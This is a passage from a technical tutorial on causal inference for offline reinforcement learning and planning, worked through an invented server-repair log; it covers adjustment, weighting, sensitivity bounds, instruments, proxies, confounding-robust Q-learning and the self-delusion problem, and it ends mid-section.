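When the conditions hold, the learner can use the last line of the derivation above to make its estimate. It takes the outcome rate after action a within each kind of case and averages these rates, weighting each by how common that kind is. This is called back-door adjustment. Under Pearl's rule for choosing s, s must contain no effects of the action and must block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. These paths are called "back doors" because they can relate the action and outcome without one causing the other. The learner may not need a record of the action's direct causes. If operators go by the colour of an alarm, and the colour depends only on severity, a record of either the colour or the severity is enough.

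In the repair example, this is the calculation that gave 0.70 for restarting, except that the two recovery rates now come from the log (200/400 and 90/100).

With hundreds of columns, there are too few cases with each combination of values to estimate outcomes by counting, so an engineer fits a model m(a, s) that predicts the outcome from the action and the recorded variables. The estimate is the average of m(restart, s) over all the faults in the log, including those where the operators waited. Averaging only over the restarted servers gives the conditional estimate again, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, however good the model is.

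A planner that observes part of the situation needs an estimate for that situation. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a state s and a further recorded variable z:

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_z P(r \mid s, a, z)\,P(z \mid s)$$

Here the planner will not observe z when it acts. Schulte and Poupart are unsure what use this has offline, because a learner without the demonstrator's information has nothing to average over. They suggest that the demonstrator could do the calculation and pass on the result. It may be more common to use this approach when information arrives late. For example, a technician's report can show a week afterwards how bad each fault was when it began. An engineer can use the report to train the planner, even though it arrives too late to help the planner handle that fault.

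### Weighting

Adjustment models how outcomes depend on the action. Inverse-probability weighting instead models how the operators chose. Their probability of taking an action in a given kind of case, P(a | s), is the propensity score, and each recorded case counts in inverse proportion to it:

$$\hat P(Y(a)=1) = \frac1n\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{y_i}{P(a \mid s_i)}$$

Here n is the number of cases in the log and yᵢ is 1 if server i recovered. Operators took action a in a fraction P(a | s) of the cases of kind s, so dividing by that fraction restores the kind to its full share. For the repair log:

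| Fault | Action | Cases | Recoveries | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Restart | 400 | 200 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 250 |
| Mild | Restart | 100 | 90 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 450 |
| Severe | Wait | 100 | 30 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 150 |
| Mild | Wait | 400 | 320 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 400 |

The weighted recoveries add up to 700 for restarting and 550 for waiting. Dividing by the thousand faults in the log gives 0.70 and 0.55.

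Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each server with a mild fault that the operators restarted now counts as five, so a few lucky recoveries among those hundred servers would noticeably change the estimate. A common rule of thumb calculates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 500 restarted servers provide about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones.

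The method suits logs in which software chose the actions and stored the probability of each choice, because the weights are then exact. When people chose the actions, the engineer has to estimate the probabilities from the log.

### Combining the two

Adjustment gives a wrong answer if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting does if the propensities are wrong. The doubly robust estimator, which James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao introduced in 1994, uses both models and needs only one of them to be right:

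$$\hat P_{DR}(Y(a)=1) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(a,s_i) + \frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}}{e(a \mid s_i)}\,\bigl(y_i - m(a,s_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here e(a | s) is the estimated propensity, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the operators took action a and 0 otherwise. The first term is the adjustment estimate. The second term adds back the outcome model's weighted errors on the cases that received action a.

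Suppose an engineer's outcome model ignores severity and predicts a recovery rate of 0.58 after every restart. On the 400 severe restarts it expects 232 recoveries and the log has 200, an error of −32, which a weight of 1.25 turns into −40. On the 100 mild ones it expects 58 and the log has 90, and a weight of 5 turns the error of 32 into 160. The total is 120, or 0.12 per fault, and 0.58 + 0.12 = 0.70. Another engineer has the right outcome model but assumes that operators restart half of all servers whatever the severity. The outcome model's errors then add up to zero within each kind of fault, so the wrong weights have nothing to multiply. The estimates for restarting in all four combinations are:

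| Outcome model | Correct propensities | Propensity of 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.58 everywhere | 0.70 | 0.58 |

In a large log, the estimator's bias is the average over s of

$$\bigl(\hat m(a,s) - m(a,s)\bigr)\left(1 - \frac{P(a \mid s)}{\hat e(a \mid s)}\right)$$

where the hats mark the engineer's models. It is a product of two errors, so if both models are nearly right the bias is much smaller than either error. If both are badly wrong, as in the bottom right of the table, the combination may be no better than the raw frequency. The name can also suggest more safety than there is. Both models use the same recorded variables, so if the log omits a common cause, neither is a check on the other.

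### When operators never restart mild cases

If operators still restarted 80% of severe faults but never restarted a mild one, the log would have 500 mild faults with a wait, of which 400 recovered, and none with a restart. The estimated recovery rate for waiting would still be 0.55, but each method would fail in a different way for restarting.

- Adjustment needs the recovery rate of mild faults after a restart, which is now 0/0. This is the best of the failures, because the engineer will notice it.
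- Weighting runs without complaint. The only restarts in the log are severe, with 200 recoveries and a weight of 1.25, so the formula gives 250/1,000 = 0.25. Restarting now looks far worse than waiting because half of the faults have dropped out of the sum. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of faults gives 0.50, which is only the recovery rate for severe faults.
- A fitted outcome model fills the gap with its own assumptions. One in which a restart adds the same amount for every kind of fault will see a gain of 20 points in severe cases, add it to the 0.8 for mild ones, and predict that all of them recover. The estimate for restarting is then 0.75. That is fairly close to the truth, but only because the invented numbers happen to be kind to this assumption. A neural network will also return a figure for mild restarts, and it is much harder to say where the figure came from.

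The recovery rate for mild faults after a restart could be anything from 0 to 1, so the log only shows that the rate for always restarting is between 0.25 and 0.75. The rate for always waiting, 0.55, lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the log whether always restarting is better. More years of the same log will not narrow the range.

The log can still support other decisions. If the planner can observe severity, it can restart servers with severe faults and wait on those with mild ones. That policy recovers 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 of all servers, compared with 0.55 for waiting, and every number in the sum comes from the log. Estimating a policy's value requires support only for the actions that policy would take. Learning how restarts affect mild faults would require restarting some of those servers. A small random share would be enough, but if only one in a thousand were restarted,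 each of those would have a weight of 1,000 in the estimate.

### Plans with several actions

Planners often choose a sequence of actions, and a new difficulty appears when one action affects something that prompts the next. In another invented data centre, half of the faulty servers have a damaged part, which nobody can see. Operators first toss a coin to decide whether to restart a server. A restart clears the error messages on sound servers but not on damaged ones, and without a restart the messages continue on both. The operators then look at the messages and swap the part on 80% of servers that still report errors and on 20% of the others. A damaged server recovers with probability 0.6 after a swap and 0.2 without one, and a sound server recovers with probability 0.9 either way.

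The restart changes only the error messages, so it has no effect on recovery if the second action is fixed in advance. An engineer wants to learn this from the log by comparing two plans, "restart, then leave the part" and "wait, then leave the part". The engineer has a reason to condition on the messages, because they prompted the swaps and indicate damage, but also a reason not to, because they are an effect of the restart.

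| Method | Restart, then leave | Wait, then leave | Apparent effect of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the messages | 0.76 | 0.55 | +0.21 |
| Compare only servers with errors | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Plan formula | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

If the engineer ignores the messages, restarting looks helpful, because among the restarted servers, operators mostly left the part alone when the errors had cleared, and those servers were sound. If the engineer compares servers with the same messages, restarting looks harmful, because a server that still reports errors after a restart is certainly damaged, while one that reports errors without a restart is damaged half the time. An ordinary regression of recovery on both actions is therefore wrong whether or not it includes the messages.

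Pearl and Robins (1995), in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, give a formula that avoids the dilemma. For two actions x₁ and x₂, with an observation z in between,

$$P(y \mid do(x_1), do(x_2)) = \sum_z P(y \mid z, x_1, x_2)\,P(z \mid x_1)$$

The formula predicts the outcome conditional on z, then averages over the values of z that the first action would produce. A restarted server still reports errors half the time, so the estimate for "restart, then leave" is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the server isn't restarted, it always reports errors, so the estimate is 0.55 with no averaging needed.

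Pearl and Robins point out another problem with plain stratification. Holding z constant removes any part of the first action's effect that passes through z. In their example, two doctors in turn prescribe bactrim, a drug that prevents a pneumonia common in AIDS patients. The second doctor considers whether the patient has had pneumonia since the first prescription, and pneumonia is also a sign of the immune weakness that can kill the patient. The first doctor consulted the patient's earlier history, which nobody recorded. The formula still works because, in Pearl and Robins's diagram, that history affects survival only through the treatments, and the plan fixes both. If the pneumonia episodes are missing from the data, their test no longer shows that the plan's effect can be estimated.

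For n actions the formula becomes

$$P(y \mid do(x_1),\dots,do(x_n)) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_n} P(y \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,x_1,\dots,x_n)\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(z_k \mid z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

where each z_k is a set of variables recorded before action k. Robins had developed expressions of this form in the 1980s under the name G-formula, and Pearl and Robins supply a test on the causal diagram for when it is valid. At each step, z_k must contain no effects of action k. Now delete the arrows out of action k and the arrows into all later actions. In the diagram that remains, the earlier actions and the variables chosen so far must separate action k from the outcome. This is the condition of no unrecorded common cause, applied to one action at a time. One trap is that a set can pass at an early step and leave no set that passes later on. Pearl and Robins prove that this can't happen if the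 engineer includes nothing unnecessary at each step.

The formula can be evaluated by simulation: draw z₁, apply x₁, draw z₂ given what has happened so far, apply x₂, and continue to the outcome. A planner does the same when it uses a world model to roll out a candidate plan. So a rollout with accurate one-step predictions estimates the effect of the plan, provided that each prediction conditions on everything that prompted the recorded action at that step.

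### Long horizons and thin support

Weighting also extends to sequences. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, with no unmeasured confounders, the expected reward of a policy π is an average over the recorded sequences in which each one has the weight

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

H is the number of actions. At each step, the ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it.

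Multiplying the ratios across steps can produce extreme weights. If operators choose between two actions by a coin toss and the new policy always takes one of them, each step that agrees with the new policy contributes a ratio of 2. After 10 such steps the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and any sequence that departs from the policy even once gets a weight of zero. Of 10,000 recorded sequences, about ten would have a nonzero weight. After 20 steps the weight is over a million. Small differences also build up: a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. The estimate is still right on average, but any single estimate may be far off.

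The problem can arise even over a short horizon. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a two-stage treatment in which a physician chooses a therapy, sees how the patient responds, and chooses again. The goal is abstinence over the following year. The best policy starts with behavioural therapy and then adds medication, and from the full model they calculate its value as 0.6758. Applying the plan formula to their table of observational probabilities gives about 0.68, as it should. But half of the patients start in a condition for which the physician chooses behavioural therapy first only about 5% of the time. The estimate for this half depends on the patients in it who received both recommended treatments, and they make up fewer than 2% of all records. Their weights reach about 42, compared with 2 to 4 for patients in the other half.

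Rollouts of a world model avoid multiplying weights, but they still depend on which states and actions the data cover. When a plan leads somewhere the data hardly cover, the model extrapolates, as the fitted outcome model did for mild restarts. Policies learned offline often diverge from the behaviour in the data, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues note, so such extrapolation is routine. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner that compares thousands of candidate plans tends to pick those whose value the model overestimates, and overestimates are most common where data are scarce.

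Most recent offline reinforcement learning methods use some form of pessimism. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the learner to actions that resemble those in the data. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not contain. That same year, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed that planners with a world model lower the predicted reward by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty.

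Pessimism guards against confident mistakes, but it may keep the planner from ever trying something better. In the log without mild restarts, a pessimistic planner that observes severity would restart severe faults and wait on mild ones. It would achieve 0.65, whereas always restarting would achieve 0.70. Accepting that loss is sensible if a bad restart could be very harmful, and an occasional randomised restart would remove the loss.

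These methods react to rare actions, so they can miss confounding when the actions are common. Both actions are common in the original repair log, so a penalty on actions with little data would not apply to either, and the planner would still wait every time.

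## Estimating effects when a reason for past actions is hidden

Adjustment and weighting both require a record of severity, which the original repair log doesn't include. The coin-toss data centre, where waiting really is better, could have produced the same log.

A third data centre would also produce this log. Of every thousand faulty servers, 640 recover and 360 stay down, whether operators restart them or wait. Operators can partly tell which servers will recover, and they restart 290 of the 640 and 210 of the 360. The log again shows 290 recoveries after 500 restarts and 350 after 500 waits, although restarting has no effect.

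| Data centre | Log: restart / wait | True effect: restart / wait | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden severity | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.55 | Restart |
| Coin toss | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.70 | Wait |
| No effect | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.64 | Neither |

These data centres differ in whether a hidden cause exists and whether the action does anything. Knowing both of those facts may still not be enough. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives two systems with the same causal diagram, in which a hidden factor U affects the action X and the outcome Y, and X also affects Y. U follows a standard normal distribution, and X is −U/2 in both systems. The outcomes are

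$$Y \leftarrow -X^2 + U^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \leftarrow X^2 + \tfrac12 U^2$$

Every record has U = −2X, so Y = 3X² in both logs. Setting X from outside breaks its link with U. Since U² averages 1, the expected outcome is then 1 − x² in one system, where x = 0 is the best action, and x² + ½ in the other, where x = 0 is the worst.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem says

The general result behind these examples is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which concerns seeing, doing and imagining. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines collapse for the structural causal model that describes the real system. The model's interventional level collapses to its observational level if every model with the same observational distribution also has the same interventional distributions. Under the theorem, the models for which one level collapses to a lower one form a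 set of measure zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds that the interventional level never collapses to the observational level. The counterfactual level can collapse to the interventional level, for instance in a fully deterministic model, where the interventional facts determine the counterfactual ones.

The theorem concerns a level of questions as a whole rather than each question in it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) states that *some* higher-level queries are not functions of lower-level information. A log can still rule out particular answers about interventions, and conditional estimates can still be right, as they are in the coin-toss data centre.

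*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that causal assumptions exclude some structural causal models, which may remove the counterexamples. The methods below differ in how much their assumptions exclude.

### Bounds that allow any hidden cause

Half of the logged faults got a restart, and 58% of those servers recovered. Let q be the unknown share of the other half that would have recovered after a restart. Then

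$$P(Y(\text{restart})=1) = 0.5 \times 0.58 + 0.5 \times q$$

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the recovery rate for restarting lies in [0.29, 0.79]. With hidden severity, q is 0.82, which gives the true rate of 0.70. By the same argument, the recovery rate for waiting lies in [0.35, 0.85]. Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They require consistency and an outcome with a known minimum and maximum, but no assumption about how operators chose.

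The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the planner can't use them to choose between restarting and waiting. Bounds of this kind couldn't settle the choice with any other log either. They would prove restarting better only if its lowest possible recovery rate exceeded the highest possible rate for waiting. The lowest rate for restarting is the share of all faults where operators restarted and the server recovered. The highest rate for waiting is one minus the share where operators waited and the server stayed down. No fault counts toward both shares, so they add up to at most one, and the lowest rate for restarting can't exceed the highest rate for waiting. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, likewise call Manski's bounds too conservative to show that one action is superior.

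The bounds become useful once they can be compared with a figure from another source. If a trial had shown that moving the work to a spare server succeeds 90% of the time, we could prove from the log that restarting and waiting both succeed less often.

### Capping the hidden influence

An engineer may believe that operators used unrecorded information but doubt that it swayed them completely. A sensitivity model turns this belief into a number. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, the hidden factor u can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Γ:

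$$\frac1\Gamma \;\le\; \frac{P(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-P(a\mid s,u))}{P(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-P(a\mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

The variable s stands for what the log records, and Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. In the data centre where fault severity is hidden, the odds of a restart are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 for a severe fault, so the true value of Γ is 4.

The cap bounds the estimate through the weights from the previous section. Each restarted case should have weight P(a | s)/P(a | s, u). The engineer can't calculate this without u, but with Γ = 4 it must lie between 0.625 and 2.5, and the weights must average 1 over the restarted cases. The lowest estimate gives every recovery the minimum weight, so it is 0.58 × 0.625 = 0.36. The highest gives every failure the minimum weight, so it is 1 − 0.42 × 0.625 = 0.74.

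| Cap Γ | Restart | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.36 to 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.81 |
| No cap | 0.29 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

At Γ = 1.4 the ranges touch at 0.64, which matches the data centre where restarting has no effect. The design sensitivity is the value of Γ at which the bounds cross a threshold that matters to the decision. The engineer can use it to ask the operators whether information outside the log could have raised the chance of a restart from 50% to 58%. Severity actually raised it to 80%, so an honest answer would stop the engineer from trusting the log. The answer would not reveal that restarting is better, because raising the cap only widens the ranges.

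The cap cannot be determined from the log. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose it from their prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors whose decisions are in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate despite confounding if its range is narrow. That advice is sound only if the cap is high enough, because any range becomes narrow as Γ approaches 1. Values of Γ from different papers also may not be comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds at two values of the hidden factor with each other, not with the average, which gives Γ = 16 in the repair example.

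Continuous actions need different limits. If operators choose how many minutes to wait before a restart, hardly any records share the same value, so the worst-case bound is nearly as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Zhang limits how fast the expected outcome and the probability density of choosing an action can change as the action changes, given the hidden factor. The analyst must again fix both limits in advance.

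### Why the bounds widen over long plans

A small hidden influence on each decision can badly bias the estimated effect of a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a case in which the actions have no effect and a hidden coin determines the outcome. Applied to restarts, their example has operators restart at each step with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if the coin is good and 1/(1 + √Γ) if it is bad. With Γ = 2, these probabilities are 59% and 41%. T restarts in a row are then Γ^(T/2) times as likely with a good coin as with a bad one. For ten steps that is 32 times, so 97% of the sequences with ten restarts end well, compared with 3% of those with ten waits.

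To allow for this, an analyst has to let the weight at every step vary, and the weights multiply. If each can lie between 0.625 and 2.5, the weight of a five-step sequence can range from about 0.1 to 98.

The bounds stay usable if the hidden influence affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses influence whether the team gives antibiotics on arrival, but later choices depend on recorded measurements. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds separated the policies with and without initial antibiotics until the cap on Γ reached 5.6. A simpler bound, which applies the largest permitted correction to each case separately, stopped separating them at 1.75.

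It also matters whether the hidden factor persists. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, contrasts a patient's socio-economic status, which rarely changes between hospital visits, with shocks to the oil supply, which may be new each quarter. If the hidden factor is new at every step, the recorded states still have the Markov property under intervention, and an analyst can compute the worst case one step at a time. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on the same assumption. Bruns-Smith compared lower bounds on a new policy's value in four simulated tasks, with hidden influence at a single step:

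| Task | Value if there were no confounding | Lower bound, new factor each step | Lower bound, persistence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Gridworld | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

The bounds that allow persistence come from the method of Namkoong and colleagues, which also uses the stricter definition of Γ. Giving both methods the same Γ improved these bounds in the toy and graph tasks but left them unusable in the other two. The tighter bounds depend on an assumption that Bruns-Smith considers unreasonable for many applications, especially in medicine. Even with that assumption, the bounds widen as the horizon grows.

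Knowledge of how the system works can narrow these bounds. A factor that strongly influences operators but barely affects what happens next causes little confounding, so Bruns-Smith adds a second cap, on how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of each next state. In the gridworld, a second cap of 2 guaranteed that the new policy beat the old one for every Γ tested, up to 10. Without it, the guarantee failed before Γ reached 3. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies sensitivity bounds to the persistent case, where the hidden factor stays fixed for a whole trajectory.

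### Using a recorded mediator

Some logs contain a variable that makes an exact answer possible even though the confounder is missing. Suppose that restarting helps only by clearing the server's memory, and that the log shows whether the memory cleared. It clears in 75% of restarts and in 25% of waits, whatever the severity. Severe faults recover at a rate of 0.6 with cleared memory and 0.2 without, and mild ones at 0.95 and 0.75. These figures reproduce the recovery rates of the original example. Without severity, the log shows:

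| Memory | Recovery after a restart | Recovery after waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.775 |
| Not cleared | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.475 |

Within each row the two rates differ only because the restarted servers had worse faults. Averaging them in the proportions in which operators chose each action, half and half, gives the effect of the memory state itself. The engineer then weights these averages by how often each action clears the memory: 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70 for restarting, and 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55 for waiting. This is Pearl's front-door formula, in which m is the mediator:

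$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\sum_{a'} P(y \mid m,a')\,P(a')$$

The formula requires the whole effect of the action to pass through the mediator. It also requires that no hidden factor influences both the action and the mediator, or both the mediator and the outcome. If a restart also moves traffic off the server, the formula misses that part of the effect. If severe faults make memory harder to clear, severity confounds both steps. The log may show no sign of either problem. The formula also needs data on restarted servers whose memory was not cleared, and there would be none if every restart cleared the memory.

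### Using an instrument

An instrument, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. It must also share no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a scheduler assigns faults at random to two shifts of operators, one of which restarts more readily. The log shows only the last two columns:

| Shift | Restarts when severe | Restarts when mild | All restarts | Recovery |
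|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 30% | 60% | 65.5% |
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 40% | 62.5% |

Both shifts receive the same mix of faults, so the extra recoveries on one shift must come from its extra restarts. That shift makes 20 more restarts per 100 faults and has three more recoveries, so the estimated effect of a restart is 0.03/0.20 = 0.15, which matches the true average effect.

The ratio equals the average effect here because the eager shift adds restarts equally to severe and mild cases. If the shifts differed only in how they treated severe faults, the ratio would be 0.20, the effect of restarting a severe fault. In general, the ratio describes the cases whose treatment the instrument changes. It equals the average effect over all cases only under a further assumption, such as the effect being the same in every case. Without such an assumption, an instrument can still give bounds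 on the average effect, which Alexander Balke and Pearl derived in 1997.

Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies every error by five. In a log of a thousand faults, split evenly between the shifts, the standard error would be about 0.15, as large as the effect. If the eager shift were also better at other repairs, and this raised its recovery rate by two percentage points, the estimate would rise to 0.25. A longer log would reduce the random error but not this bias.

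### Using proxies for the hidden cause

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden factor. Suppose an alarm depends only on a fault's severity, showing red for 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the alarm's colour as if it were severity gives estimates of 0.61 for restarting and 0.66 for waiting. The gap shrinks, but the planner still chooses to wait.

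The engineer can improve the estimates by using the alarm's accuracy. Of the 500 restarted servers, 340 had a red alarm. If S of them had severe faults, then 0.8S + 0.2(500 − S) = 340, so S = 400. Of the 290 that recovered, 178 had a red alarm, so the same calculation gives 200 recoveries from severe faults. Repeating it for the waits reproduces the full table from the original example, and back-door adjustment then gives recovery rates of 0.70 for restarting and 0.55 for waiting.

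The proxy's accuracy is often unknown. A second proxy can make up for this if the two are related only through the hidden factor and the action. One may influence operators but not recovery, and the other may influence recovery but not operators. The proxies must also distinguish the values of the hidden factor, so an alarm with two colours can't stand in for five grades of severity. Even when a proxy meets these conditions, a weak one magnifies errors in the estimate. The calculation above divides by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but if the alarm showed red for 55% of severe faults and 45% of mild ones, it would divide by 0.1.

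Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine proxies with instruments and negative controls (variables that cannot affect the outcome or that the action cannot affect). Their method uses several datasets from different places, because one dataset may lack what another provides. They prove that, if the causal assumptions hold, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for single decisions with a simple class of models, where N is the amount of data.

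da Costa Cunha and colleagues report 65% higher reward from a proxy-based method under confounding. They measured it on benchmarks of their own that simulate dosing, pricing and targeting decisions. This shows that the correction can work when a suitable proxy exists, but not how often real logs contain one.

### Running an experiment

A randomised trial needs none of these variables. Suppose the company sets the next 400 repairs at random, restarting 200 servers and waiting on 200. The standard error of the difference in recovery rates is

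$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{200}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

The true difference of 0.15 is about three standard errors, so the trial would very probably show that restarting is better. The 200 waits would lead to about 30 fewer recoveries than restarting every server. The whole trial would lead to about 6 fewer recoveries than leaving the operators in charge.

Once the trial is over, its results can be combined with the log to estimate how restarting affects the servers operators restarted and those they left alone, which neither dataset could show by itself. The trial puts the recovery rate for always restarting at about 0.70. Substituting this into the equation for the worst-case bounds gives q = 0.82, the recovery rate that the servers left alone would have had if restarted. Those servers actually recovered at a rate of 0.70, so restarting would have raised their recovery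 rate by 12 percentage points. The same reasoning shows that restarting raised the rate by 18 points for the servers operators did restart.

A planner would be mistaken to count the thousand logged faults as its own trials. If it did so and always picked the action with the higher average, it would start with waiting at 0.70 and restarting at 0.58. Each new wait succeeds 55% of the time, so the planner would need about 2,000 of them before the average for waiting fell to 0.58 and it tried a restart. By then it would have lost about 300 recoveries.

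Bareinboim and colleagues study a safer way to combine the two, called causal offline-to-online learning. For a single repeated choice, the learner makes an optimistic estimate for each action from its own trials and caps it at the upper bound from the log. Suppose operators at another company responded to 70% of faults by reinstalling the software, and 20% of those servers recovered. The upper bound for reinstalling is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. A learner that finds restarts working 70% of the time then has no reason to try reinstalling. In the repair example, the upper bounds are 0.79 and 0.85, both above 0.70, so the log would not shorten the trial. Bounds from logs shorten trials most when operators often took an action that seldom worked.

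### Confounding-robust reinforcement learning

Recent work builds worst-case bounds into reinforcement learning itself. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modify the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the long-run reward of each action in each state. Their version learns a lower bound on that reward:

$$\underline Q(s,a) = P(a\mid s)\,\mathbb E\bigl[r+\gamma \max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a') \mid s,a\bigr] + \bigl(1-P(a\mid s)\bigr)\bigl[r_{\min}+\gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

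Here r is the reward, r_min the smallest possible reward, s′ the next state and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. When the demonstrator took action a, the algorithm learns from the reward and next state that followed. When the demonstrator took another action, the algorithm assumes that a would have led to the smallest possible reward and the worst next state. With one decision and a reward of 0 or 1, the estimate is the lower end of the worst-case range.

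The method guarantees a minimum but may not find the best action. In the repair example, the lower bounds are 0.29 for restarting and 0.35 for waiting, so a planner that picks the action with the highest lower bound still waits. Waiting is guaranteed to yield at least 0.35 and actually yields 0.55, but restarting would yield 0.70.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve Atari games. A skilled demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw its play with part of the screen masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent's paddle and the score. They trained every agent for a million steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the average results were:

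| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal DQN, from the demonstrator's play | 1.04 |
| Standard DQN, from its own play on masked screens | 0.13 |
| Standard DQN, from the demonstrator's play | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory, from the demonstrator's play | 0.09 |

The causal version outscored the demonstrator in seven games. The difference is large, but several features of the design favoured the causal version. Li and colleagues acknowledge that winning at Pong doesn't require the masked areas. They also note that the DQN learning from its own play usually starts to improve only after about three million steps, so its results at one million reflect its slow start more than its limit. The causal version also heavily penalises actions that the demonstrator rarely took, which none of the standard versions do. With a skilled demonstrator, that penalty alone might explain much of the gain. A comparison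 with conservative Q-learning would help to separate the effect of the penalty from any benefit of accounting for the hidden factor. The theory also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, but an opponent's paddle stays near its previous position.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach to continuous movement and lets the learner try actions itself. In its version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent that generated the offline data sees all 11 state variables, but the online learner can't see the angle of the thigh joint. The method uses the confounded data to calculate bounds on how good each state is, then converts them into extra rewards that guide exploration. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they depend only on the change in a score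 attached to each state. With rewards of this form, loose bounds can slow learning but don't change the best policy.

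## Planning with the agent's own actions as interventions

A model can match its training data exactly and still mislead the planner that uses it. In the repair example, the planner misinterpreted the operators' actions. A planner can also misinterpret its own past or proposed actions if it treats them as though someone better informed had chosen them.

### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One contains a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

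This model forecasts the expert perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert chooses, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Suppose the model now has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the opened box and o its contents. If the model conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it calculates

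$$P(o=+1 \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

because in the records the prize was always in the opened box. It becomes certain of success whichever box it picks. The correct calculation leaves the probability of θ alone:

$$P(o=+1 \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

In this error, called self-delusion, the agent treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that did not influence the action. The expert's choice was good evidence because the prize's location caused it. An evidentialist who uses the probability of a prize given her own uninformed choice also gets 1/2.

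Self-delusion also removes any reason to gather information. Suppose the agent can look inside a box first, at a reward penalty of 0.1. Looking is worth 0.9, and opening a box blindly is worth 0 on average. The deluded planner values opening a box blindly at 1, so it never looks.

Correcting the error requires knowing the causal structure. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the first calculation would be correct.

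### Past actions and past observations

The same mistake affects how an agent learns from its history. After an action and an observation, there are two ways to update the probability of θ:

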